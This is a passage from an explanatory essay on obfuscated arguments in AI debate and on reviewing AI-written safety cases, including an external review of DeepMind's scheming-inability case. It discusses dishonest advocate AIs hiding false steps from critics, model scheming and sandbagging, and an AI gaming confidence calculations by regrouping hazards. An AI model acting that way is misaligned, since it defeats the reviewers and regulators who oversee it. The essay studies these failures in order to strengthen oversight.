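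Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a researcher who wants to combine the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement. The advocate lists every study with the reason for including or excluding it, and the critic might dispute a single exclusion.

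People may disagree about that exclusion, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. The advocate might predict that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study. The two debaters then jointly draw a random number that neither can rig, to decide which answer the rest of the argument will use. If the critic thinks the prediction is wrong, it can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and the advocate wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

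This version requires that if no prediction is off by more than some amount δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times δ, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, which can make the protocol useless for a conjunctive argument. Suppose a safety case has 400 leaves and fails if a rater rejects any of them. If each leaf has a 99.9% chance of acceptance, the whole case passes 67% of the time. At 99.8%, it passes 45% of the time. A change of a tenth of a percentage point at each leaf moves the result by 22 points, so K must exceed 220 and its square must exceed 48,000, and the judge would do better to check all 400 leaves.

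Even when K is 1, the published protocol, with its stated constants, requires about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. A practical version would surely need far fewer, since the constants in a proof can be much larger than necessary. But the theorem guarantees only that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so the number can still be large.

### Why this removes obfuscation, and what it costs

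In the first version of the protocol, the critic can follow the same instructions as the advocate, compare their results, and name the first step that doesn't follow. This takes about as much computing as an honest advocate needs. The advocate can't include a claim whose truth neither side knows, because every entry is either a mechanical step or a human judgement that both debaters can predict. Having far more computing than the critic doesn't help the advocate, because it still has to write its false step where the critic can see it.

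These conditions are demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgement. They also don't resolve what happens if human judgement is wrong on some questions. If human reviewers would accept a false leaf, an honest critic can't win by pointing to it.

The main drawback is length, because the advocate has to write out every step that a human might need to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later paper on prover–estimator debate gives the example of a large software change. The advocate would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, instead of explaining only the parts the critic disputes.

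The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that a debate can be far shorter than the full argument. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in t steps, and a human could follow each step only if it were expanded into t smaller ones. The full argument then has t² steps, while a recursive debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 2t. If t is 1,000, the full argument has a million steps and the debate about 2,000. With four levels of steps instead of two, the full argument has 10^12 steps and the debate about 4,000.

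According to the post, the full argument could be hopelessly long even if human thought and AI systems can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A widely held thesis in computer science implies this limit, since both carry out computations, but a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. For example, the number of steps could grow to its hundredth power. A system might have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data whose full justification would be about as long as the data.

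A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed something close to doubly-efficient debate in 2020, three years before the paper. Each side would write a complete argument in language the judge understands, and the other could then quote passages and call them unsupported. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined debates running in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full. If the debaters run in polynomial time, this restricts debate to problems in the complexity class MA.

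### Attempts to bring recursion back

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tries to recover the savings by adding a second oracle to the model. The first oracle represents human judgement, and the second represents what the AI debaters know. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know", and the second can answer every question the first can, and more. The advocate writes a short argument using the second oracle, and the debate expands only the step the critic disputes.

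But the advocate can now build its argument from questions to which the second oracle answers "I don't know", and assert its own answer to each. One of these asserted answers may be false without either side knowing which. The critic has to expand every step to find it, so the computation required is again t².

As a remedy, the post proposes that the critic show that the advocate is only pretending to know. The critic invents a similar problem to which it secretly has the answer, and gives it to a copy of the advocate that hasn't seen the debate. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two large primes it has chosen and asks the copy which intervals contain a factor. A wrong answer shows that the advocate can't solve problems of this kind. This works only if the critic can construct such problems, which the post calls trapdoor instances, and the advocate can't tell them from real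 ones.

In some problems, the critic can't plant a solution. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the problem is to find an input that produces a fixed output, the critic would have to find one itself, which is hard. But the critic can plant a solution if it may choose the output, because it can pick an input, compute the output and use that output in the problem.

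Trying to guarantee trapdoors by requiring every type of problem to appear about as often as its opposite would force debaters with limited computing to answer questions they can't. The requirement would let the critic pick a candidate solution at random and pose whichever version of the problem it solves. But the opposite of an easy problem can be intractable. For example, it is easy to decide whether a network has a route between two points shorter than a given length, but nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether it has a route longer than that length that visits no point twice.

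A commenter raised a simpler difficulty, that the copy could just answer "I don't know". One author agreed that this would count against the advocate only if the invented problem were known to be about as hard as the real one. The author didn't know how to state that condition usefully, and said they had a different protocol with better properties. This was presumably prover–estimator debate, which the group published the following year and which depends on a condition called stability.

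The comments also contain a more practical suggestion for questions such as "What is the best plan?", where a debater can usually find a better answer by working longer. One author thinks mild obfuscation is common there, but that an honest critic will often win if it gets more computing than the advocate. One could therefore run the debate twice, giving a different side more computing each time, and see whether the answer changes. This wouldn't help with factoring, where much more work may still reveal nothing. It might help with a flaw that just takes a lot of computing to find, but nobody appears to have tested it.

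### The same failure without an opponent

Iterated amplification, another proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge, has a similar weakness. A person splits a difficult question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The next model is trained on the combined answer and can help with harder questions.

In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument: a question is split into smaller ones, including some the model doesn't know how to answer. The model answers them anyway, and the person combines the answers into a wrong conclusion. This can look the same as a good split that leads to a right conclusion, and sometimes the only way to tell them apart is to unpack the entire tree of questions. Removing the dishonest debater therefore wouldn't be enough to remove the problem,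 since no one in this procedure has the task of defending a false answer.

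## From debate trees to goal-structured safety cases

Debate researchers found obfuscated arguments in physics puzzles and built toy versions from prime numbers and formal logic. No published work appears to apply their result directly to the text of a safety case, so applying it there is an inference by analogy. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues comes closest, but its assumption about obfuscated arguments concerns how a system is trained. Someone could accept that assumption and still worry that a long safety case submitted to a regulator contains an obfuscated argument.

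### One safety case in two vocabularies

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains customers' databases. The worst thing anyone expects of the agent is that it might expose a customer's private records to the internet, perhaps only in unusual circumstances. Another AI system writes the safety case. It picks ten yes-or-no questions about a job, such as whether a backup is running and whether an engineer is watching, and treats each combination of answers as a separate region of operating conditions. Ten questions give 2^10, or 1,024, regions. Testers run 1,000 jobs in each region, and the agent exposes nothing. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the case looks like this:

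- Goal G1: The agent is free of catastrophic behaviour in all permitted operating conditions.
- Context C1: "Catastrophic behaviour" means exposing a customer's private records.
- Strategy S1: Argument over each of the 1,024 regions.
- Assumption A1: The ten questions cover every circumstance that affects the agent's behaviour.
- Justification J1: All the agent's known faults depended on circumstances of this kind.
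- Goals R1 to R1024: The agent is free of catastrophic behaviour in region 1, in region 2, and so on.
- Solutions Sn1 to Sn1024: Report of the 1,000 test jobs in region 1, in region 2, and so on.

Most of this has a counterpart in a debate:

| In a debate | In GSN | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | G1 and R1 to R1024 |
| Splitting a claim into sub-claims | Strategy, with arrows to the sub-goals | S1 |
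| Leaf | Lowest goal, with its solution | R1 with Sn1, R2 with Sn2, and so on |
| No direct counterpart | Context, assumption, justification | C1, A1, J1 |

A goal in a safety case matches a claim in a debate tree almost exactly. SCSC's standard requires each goal to be a single proposition, so a critic can dispute R17 much as a debater disputes a sub-claim.

GSN strategies match the parts of a debate less well. In a debate, the advocate asserts that the sub-claims imply the claim, and the critic can attack that assertion instead of a sub-claim. In GSN, the author makes this assertion by drawing arrows between the goals, and the strategy only describes it. Under SCSC's rules, removing the strategy box wouldn't change what the author asserts. A critic who thinks the agent could be unsafe even if all 1,024 regions are safe therefore has to attack an assertion that no box on the diagram states.

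A leaf corresponds to two boxes and the arrow between them. According to SCSC, solutions contain no claims, because they are only references to evidence. Sn17 is the name of a report, so it can't be true or false. By drawing the arrow, the author asserts that the report is enough to establish R17, which can be wrong even if everything in the report is right.

The notation also affects how easily one error can invalidate the whole case. In core GSN, two strategies drawn under one goal are both treated as necessary. If the database case had a second line of argument, say about software that blocks suspicious transfers, the diagram wouldn't show that either line might be enough by itself.

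One element can also support several goals, which a debate tree doesn't normally allow. All 1,024 reports might depend on the same test software, and a bug in it could spoil every region at once. A reviewer might find that bug by examining any one report closely enough, whereas a flaw confined to one branch is much harder to find.

### One exposure, somewhere

Suppose that in one region, number 613, the agent exposes records about once in 10,000 jobs. There was a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) that the 1,000 test jobs there would expose no records, and none did.

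The company then runs a trial in which customers give the agent 10 million real jobs, spread evenly over the regions. No customer wants to admit to a leak, so software encrypts their reports and reveals only the total number of exposures, which is one.

If the count is right, G1 is false, and so is at least one of the 1,024 regional goals. Neither the AI system that wrote the case nor a second one assigned to attack it can identify which. If only one region is faulty, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being it. Barnes and Christiano's argument about RSA-2048 has the same structure, with two branches instead of 1,024.

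Spot checks are even less likely to find the fault than the sampling odds alone imply. A reviewer who picks 50 regions at random has about a 1 in 20 chance of including region 613. But its report looks like all the others, and if she orders another 1,000 test jobs there, they will reveal the fault only about 1 time in 10. Her overall chance of finding it is therefore about 1 in 200.

The analogy with factoring is imperfect. Nobody knows a quick test for whether RSA-2048 has a factor in a given half of the range, but the company could have asked its customers for ten more totals, each counting exposures only on jobs where the answer to one of the ten questions was yes. With a single exposure, those totals would have identified the region. The company could still run a second trial this way, but it would succeed only by exposing another customer's records, and there is a 38% chance that no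 exposure would occur. An engineering flaw may therefore stay hidden because finding it would be slow or harmful, even if it wouldn't be mathematically hard.

A safety reviewer can make better use of the count than a debate judge can. In a recursive debate, the last disputed claim would almost always be about a region where the agent is safe, so the dishonest advocate would win. The reviewer can treat the count as a rebutting defeater against G1 and reject the case without learning which region is faulty.

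She faces much the same difficulty as the judge of an obfuscated argument if the author disputes the count, for example by suggesting that a customer misread a log.

### The same case without the count

Without the customer trial, the safety case would have the same goals, strategy and reports, but nobody would know that its conclusion, G1, was wrong. The author might sincerely believe it, the critic would have no particular reason to doubt it, and the reviewer would get no warning. In Barnes and Christiano's description, by contrast, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and the honest one can at least tell the judge.

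The clean reports provide very little evidence against a fault as rare as the one in region 613. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that one region has such a fault. If one does, there is a 90% chance that all the reports will be clean, and if none does, they will certainly all be clean. After reading the reports, which cover more than a million test jobs, she should lower her estimate only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%. The tests are still useful, because they would almost certainly have caught a fault that appeared once in 100 jobs.

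The version without the count is probably more realistic. A developer who had the count would presumably fix the agent or withdraw the case, so most flawed cases that reach a reviewer will be ones without such a warning. A developer could also run the trial and, by bad luck, see no failures. The first trial had a 38% chance of producing a total of zero, as would a second, and the author would then have cited that result as further evidence for G1.

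### Statements beside the tree

C1, A1 and J1 sit beside the tree, so a critic who only moves downwards, as in a recursive debate, never reaches them.

C1 fixes the meaning of "catastrophic behaviour" for every goal under G1. This makes it harder for an advocate to change meanings partway through the argument, which Barnes and Christiano needed cross-examination to prevent. But a bad definition in C1 affects all 1,024 regional goals and appears only once. An author could make every goal easier to satisfy by narrowing the definition, and a reviewer who sampled regions could read many accurate reports without noticing the change.

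In a recursive debate, the critic can demand support for any statement, but GSN lets an author state assumptions without supporting them. Suppose the agent behaves differently when a second agent is working on the same database. Then A1 is false, and testers who always ran one agent at a time wouldn't have noticed. The reviewer can still challenge A1, but the safety case contains no argument for it that she can inspect.

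A justification explains why the author chose a particular claim or approach and, according to SCSC, doesn't change what the claim means. If J1 were false because two old faults had nothing to do with any of the ten questions, G1 would still mean the same thing, but the reviewer would lose her reason for trusting the division into regions.

### Where the leaves stop

A safety case is written out in full, like the arguments in doubly-efficient debate, but the guarantee for those debates depends on steps small enough for a human to judge. The leaves of a safety case are usually much larger than that. Sn613, for example, refers to a report on 1,000 jobs. To learn why the agent behaved well on them, a reviewer would need 1,000 transcripts and some understanding of the agent's internal workings.

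*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a realistic example of where authors stop breaking claims into subclaims. It sets out an argument that an AI system can't significantly help cyberattackers. The upper claims are broad, and the lower ones are specific enough for test results to support them directly. One lower claim is that the system didn't score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of vulnerability discovery tasks. A reviewer can check the score in a minute, but has to examine the tasks and the baseline to judge how relevant it is to real attacks.

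*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expands part of the same argument and makes this kind of gap visible. One item of evidence is a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking down dangerous systems, and a side-claim states that the testing represents real-world conditions. This is an improvement because a critic now has a statement to dispute, but the added claim needs its own support. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument.

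Steps from test results to safety claims are inductive, so the conclusion can be false even if the premises are true and the reasoning is reasonable. In the database case, the testers' reports are all accurate, and the step from Sn613 to R613 is as reasonable as the step from Sn612 to R612, but R613 is false. Even a critic with unlimited time to read the whole document would find nothing in it that distinguishes the two steps.

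Small doubts about individual steps also add up over a long case. If a reviewer is 99.9% confident of each of 1,024 regional goals, and the regions are independent, she should be only about 36% confident that all the goals are true. A critic can raise this objection without a pooled count and without pointing to any region. It is a good objection to the strength of the case, but it applies equally to an agent with no faulty region.

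### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Suppose the agent exposes no records in any region but quietly corrupts backups when storage runs low. C1 defines catastrophic behaviour as exposing records, so the testers never looked at the backups. All the regional goals are true as worded and the reports are accurate, but the agent isn't safe. Since no leaf is false, the debate can't arrive at a false one, however well the critic chooses branches.

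The author could turn the omission into a false statement by writing down an assumption such as SCSC's example, that all credible hazards have been identified. The reviewer would then know to look for a missing hazard, but she would still have to think of it herself. That may be easier for her than finding region 613, because an experienced database engineer might ask about backups within minutes, while experience doesn't help with picking one region out of 1,024 that look alike.

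Omissions have caused accidents in older industries. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the stage at which engineers check that a system meets its safety requirements. They say the failures have all been in validation, which is supposed to establish that the requirements deal with every hazard, and sometimes in the analysis that identifies the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes that involved the MCAS flight-control software, before which nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby think verification is also difficult for AI systems, so omissions may account for a smaller share of failures there. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI may become rubber-stamp documents unless they reflect a systematic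 process of identifying hazards and controlling their risks.

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed without any adversary. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up in 2004 and 2005, with the defence firm QinetiQ in an independent role. In September 2006, leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe on one of the aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said that the exercise had produced a large amount of paperwork that described the aircraft as safe but missed obvious risks. The safety case wasn't an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, because the risks were obvious enough that competent reviewers could have found the error, though they didn't.

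### Ordinary fallacies

Most bad arguments in safety cases are easier to recognise than the one about region 613. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), list 33 fallacies in eight categories. They adapted the list from general catalogues of fallacies after two of them had reviewed three real safety cases. They chose those cases partly because readers could follow them without expert knowledge of the technology.

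One safety case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. It gave four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one premise was relevant. The other three stated that the developers had specified various parts of the training, which a reader without aviation expertise can recognize as irrelevant to the claim.

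The taxonomy lists "verbose argument" among arguments whose irrelevant material may distract a reader from a weakly supported claim. This is close to what people usually mean by obfuscation. But a patient reader can remove irrelevant material, and the database case has none, because R613 is worded like its neighbours and is necessary.

A reviewer using the taxonomy could fairly write "insufficient sample size" next to R613, since 1,000 jobs can't rule out a fault that appears once in 10,000. The same comment would apply to every other region, including those where the agent is safe, so it wouldn't help anyone find the fault, though it would be a sensible reason to ask for more tests.

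Another entry, "fallacious composition", means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, without considering how the parts interact. Greenwell and colleagues found it in a preliminary study for a unified European air traffic system. One of the study's arguments covered each area separately but left out handovers of aircraft between controllers. The database case could have the same gap if every test job stayed within one region. A real job may begin while a backup is running and continue after it finishes, and the change itself may trigger a fault. G1 would then be false even if all 1,024 regional goals were true of the jobs the testers had in mind.

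Reviewers can miss recognisable fallacies too. The two readers of the case on vertical separation flagged 29 fallacies between them, and only four were on both lists. Part of the difference is trivial, because one reader stopped marking an error that kept recurring. But outside that error's category, one reader flagged ten fallacies and the other flagged three, with none in common. The case probably contains others that neither noticed.

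Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, wanted software to do some of the reviewing, because manual review requires expensive expertise. This approach is promising for fallacies with a recognisable form. Greenwell and colleagues also assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, and their taxonomy leaves out deceptive fallacies. An AI-written case might well violate that assumption, but an obfuscated argument can also arise without deception.

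### An outside review of a published AI safety case

There is little evidence about how well outsiders can check an AI company's safety case. The most detailed example is Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top-level claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two main parts:

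1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of itself and its surroundings.
2. According to test results, the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

A team of six worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a demanding method for writing and examining safety cases that Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, developed with Rushby. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then examined the logic of every step, listed defeaters, and worked out for themselves how the model might cause severe harm. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against important parts of the original.

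The reviewers most directly attacked the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because a single change with privileged access was enough. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. If they are right about stealth, the safety case loses one of its two supports and depends on the other, the model's lack of situational awareness.

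Barrett and colleagues also judged that the test results moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim the case needs, that the model would lack these abilities in actual use. DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). The reviewers declined to report numerical probabilities because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

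Much of what the reviewers wanted to examine was missing from DeepMind's published case. It didn't define severe harm, so they wrote their own definition. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools and memory. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" covered one research division or all of Google's 185,000 employees. They had no full description of human oversight and no hazard analysis or risk estimates behind the argument. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of the top-level claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end.

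It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if the case was only research. They said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and praised DeepMind for publishing a case clear enough to criticise.

The team found missing definitions, weak inferences and absent documents in a short case that people had written. Many of these concerns appeared in some form in the team's combined notes from the first reading. Finding such flaws is useful, but reviewing an obfuscated argument can mean finding one false claim among a thousand that look equally sound. The review is therefore not evidence that a similar team would find region 613, or that four person-months would be enough for a case hundreds of times as long.

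The review illustrates that a reviewer can reject a safety case without showing that the model could scheme, or even that any particular claim is false. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they discovered very early and asked for the missing information before going further.

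## What reviewers may conclude when they find no flaw

A reviewer who reads a long AI-written safety case, runs a critic on it and finds nothing wrong has a harder decision than the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who had plenty of objections. She has to decide how confident her confidence in the parts should make her in the whole case, and how much more confident she should be because the critic found no flaw.

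### How doubt adds up

Suppose a conjunctive argument has 100 leaves, nobody disputes the steps between them, and the reviewer is 99% confident of each leaf. If the leaves are independent, so that learning whether one is true wouldn't change her confidence in the others, she should be about 37% (0.99^100) confident that all of them are true. If she is 99.9% confident of each leaf, she should be about 90% confident that all of them are true.

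*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works backwards from the desired overall confidence. For a fragment of a cyber misuse case with seven components, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. The paper describes this as very challenging, especially where the components are judgements about the future. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 components would require about 99.95% confidence in each.

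The leaves of a real safety case are rarely independent, but one bound holds however they are related. The chance that at least one leaf is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each one is false. Writing "doubt" for one minus confidence,

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the leaves).

If an argument has 100 leaves and the reviewer has 0.1% doubt about each, the doubts sum to 10%, so the reviewer can be at least 90% confident in the whole argument. If the doubt about each leaf is 1%, the doubts sum to 100% and the lower bound on confidence falls to zero.

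An obfuscated argument can be this worst case. After the customers' count in the database case, and assuming a single faulty region, the reviewer should have been 99.9% confident of each regional goal and certain that they weren't all true. Multiplying the 1,024 figures together would still have given her a probability of more than a third that they were all true. The multiplication goes wrong because if the fault is in region 613, it isn't in region 12, so the doubts never overlap and they add up to 100%.

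Shared assumptions have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 leaves all depend on the same test software, there is a 1% chance of a bug that makes every leaf false, and nothing else can go wrong. The reviewer should be 99% confident of each leaf and of the whole, because the leaves fail together or not at all. If only half of the doubt about each leaf comes from the software and the rest from independent causes, her confidence in the whole should be about 60%.

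A reviewer who is 99% confident of each of 100 leaves could justifiably have any confidence in the whole argument from zero to 99%, depending on what the leaves have in common. It helps to judge a shared assumption once, separately. If she is 90% sure that the test software works and, given that it does, 99.9% sure of each leaf independently of the others, she should be about 81% confident of the whole argument.

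### What a critic's silence is worth

Instead of judging every leaf, a reviewer can start from how often cases of this kind turn out to be sound and then take the critic's report into account. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the case is sound. The critic never objects to a sound case, and if the case is flawed, it finds a flaw with probability d, its detection rate. By Bayes' rule,

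P(sound, given silence) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − d)).

The second term in the denominator is the chance that the case is flawed and the critic misses it. If the critic would catch a flaw 5% of the time, its failure to find one raises the probability that the case is sound from 70% to about 71%. With a 90% detection rate, the probability rises to about 96%. To reach 99%, the detection rate would have to be almost 98%.

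A reviewer who doesn't know what share of flaws the critic detects can't tell how strongly its failure to find one supports the safety case. Reviewers can estimate that share by planting known errors in safety cases and counting how many the critic finds, provided that the planted errors are as hard to find as the ones that worry the reviewer.

An average detection rate can mislead her. Suppose the 30% chance of a flaw consists of a 25% chance of an ordinary flaw, which the critic catches 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of an obfuscated one, which it catches 5% of the time. The critic then catches 80% of flaws on average, and if it finds none, the probability that the case is sound rises from 70% to about 92%. But the obfuscated flaw's share of the remaining risk rises from one sixth to about four fifths. A second critic with the same abilities would add little, because most of the remaining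 risk comes from the kind of flaw it rarely catches.

Repeating the review helps only if the critics fail for different reasons. Five critics that each catch 5% of flaws independently would together catch about 23%, and if all five found nothing, a reviewer's confidence that the safety case is sound would rise from 70% to 75%. Five copies of one AI system might well all miss the same flaw, in which case five reviews that find nothing provide no more evidence than one.

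Software that passes its tests presents the same problem as an argument in which a critic finds no flaw. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) works through an example in which the software is about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Incorrect software passes the tests 33% of the time, mainly because the procedure that decides whether a test has passed is unreliable. A pass raises the probability of correctness to 99.5%. If the testers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time, and a pass raises the probability to 99.85%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they invented these inputs. A reviewer who invented inputs for an AI critic would get an equally precise and equally unsupported answer.

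### When the critic says that a flaw must be somewhere

A critic can also object to a sound case. It can say of any long case that there must be a flaw somewhere, and training can push it towards saying so even when there is none. This false objection can seem plausible because small doubts about many leaf claims add up.

The reviewer should take this doubt seriously, but she shouldn't count it twice. If she allowed for the length of the case when she estimated a 70% chance that it was sound, she learns nothing when the critic points out that the case is long. An objection is evidence of a flaw only if the critic raises it more often against flawed cases than against sound ones. If the critic objects to 90% of flawed cases and 10% of sound ones, an objection lowers the probability that the case is sound from 70% to about 21%. If it objects to 90% of both, the probability stays at 70% whether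 the critic objects or not.

By this test, the customers' count in the database case is good evidence even though it doesn't identify a region, because an agent that was safe in every region wouldn't have exposed any records.

If the critic offers only general doubt and the author can't remove it, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator might accept a case unless someone shows a flaw, or reject it unless the author shows that it is sound. Suppose the regulator receives 1,000 long cases, 700 sound and 300 flawed. Suppose also that the critic raises no false alarms and no author can show that a flawed case is sound.

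| Rule | Flawed cases accepted | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the critic shows a flaw, when it finds 5% of them | 285 | 0 |
| Accept unless the critic shows a flaw, when it finds 90% of them | 30 | 0 |
| Reject unless the author shows soundness, when half the authors of sound cases can | 0 | 350 |
| Reject unless the author shows soundness, when no author can | 0 | 700 |

If reviewers accept a case by default when they find no flaw, they reward advocates for writing cases whose flaws nobody can find. Rejecting by default removes that reward, but it lets a critic block any long case by insisting that the author hasn't proved enough. If authors can't show that long cases are sound, rejecting by default effectively bans them.

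Whether reviewers should accept a case when the critic finds no flaw depends on how much worse it is to accept a flawed case than to reject a sound one. If the critic finds 5% of flaws, accepting makes sense only if the first mistake is less than about two and a half times as bad as the second. If it finds 90%, the limit is about 23 times. If the first mistake is a thousand times as bad, which seems a modest figure for a system that could cause a catastrophe, the critic would have to find about 99.8% of flaws to justify acceptance.

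These limits treat every mistaken approval as equally bad. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether anyone could then undo it. Accepting by default is therefore easier to defend for a coding assistant, which a company can withdraw, than for a model whose weights it has published and can't recall.

Assurance engineers generally put the burden of proof on the author. In the same paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance, and they want reviewers to accept a step only if they can't conceive of new information that would change their minds. That standard is sensible when a reviewer has a particular doubt about a step. But a reviewer who applied it literally to the whole case would have to reject the case, because anyone can conceive of learning that one of its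 1,024 leaves is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method lets an author record a doubt that nobody can trace to a particular place. They would treat it as a residual doubt, which the author has to show poses little risk. This works for warnings from software that checks code automatically, where ten minor warnings may be tolerable but a hundred may not be. It doesn't work well for an obfuscated argument, because a single false leaf is enough to undermine the conclusion. The author would have to show that such a leaf is very unlikely, which is what the reviewer was trying to find out.

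### How assurance practice puts numbers on confidence

For decades, researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five use Bayesian belief networks, which diagram how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six use the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence or a related theory, which measures uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one takes weighted averages.

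Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's own worked example. They then changed the example to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer, keeping the original weights and formulas so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They couldn't reproduce a worked example for two of the other three, and they couldn't turn the third's example into a plausible test.

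One of their counterexamples is an argument that engineers have dealt with each of 21 hazards. When all the evidence is good, the technique rates the support for the top claim at 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then cut the rating of the evidence for one hazard from 0.8 to 0.05, or almost worthless. The support for the top claim falls only to 0.765, and the technique still rates the argument as acceptable, because the good evidence for the other 20 hazards outweighs the bad evidence for this one.

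Next, they described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The support for the top claim fell to 0.079. An author could therefore turn a failing case into a passing one by dividing up the hazards differently, and an AI system trained to get cases accepted might well discover this.

In another example, when reviewers' confidence that engineers had identified every hazard fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique would give a high confidence score to a list of hazards drawn up by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another, because the score depends on whether there is information about the engineers' competence, even if that information shows they are incompetent.

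The techniques had little supporting evidence. One team tested its formulas on 31 master's students, but used the same data to set the formulas and to assess them. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents, but accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. They conclude that nobody can yet justify relying on calculated confidence to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They are right to place the burden of proof on the techniques' proponents, though their counterexamples don't show that every calculation of this kind must fail.

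Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because reviewers must judge the argument logically sound before they calculate anything. Reviewers would catch the hazard with worthless evidence at that stage. This is a good answer when reviewers know which leaf is weak, but in an obfuscated argument they would judge the false leaf true along with all the others and then do the calculation.

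The calculation also depends heavily on how the sub-claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidences or add doubts, but no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low totals for large arguments and mostly ignore an argument's structure. In one of their examples, three sub-claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The confidence in the parent claim is 55% if reviewers add the doubts, 61% if they multiply the confidences, and 99.7% if the sub-claims are independent lines of argument for the same conclusion.

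They recommend a weighted average for an argument that divides the possible dangers into separate regions. In the database case, equal weights and 99.9% confidence in each region give 99.9% for the top claim. That is a reasonable estimate of how much of the danger the tests have dealt with, but a bad estimate of the chance that G1 is true. G1 is the claim that the agent is safe in every region. If the reviewer knew that one region was faulty but not which, G1 would be false, yet the average would still be 99.9%. She would have to notice that the known fault contradicts G1 before she calculated the average.

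*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that a developer can often get more confidence by claiming less. The database company could claim that the agent exposes records in no more than three jobs per million, averaged over all regions. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no exposures in 1,024,000 test jobs would be less than 5%. The fault in region 613 causes about one exposure in ten million jobs, so it doesn't make this claim false. Whether three exposures per million jobs is acceptable is a separate question, and for some harms it wouldn't be.

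### Would sensitivity analysis find the flaw?

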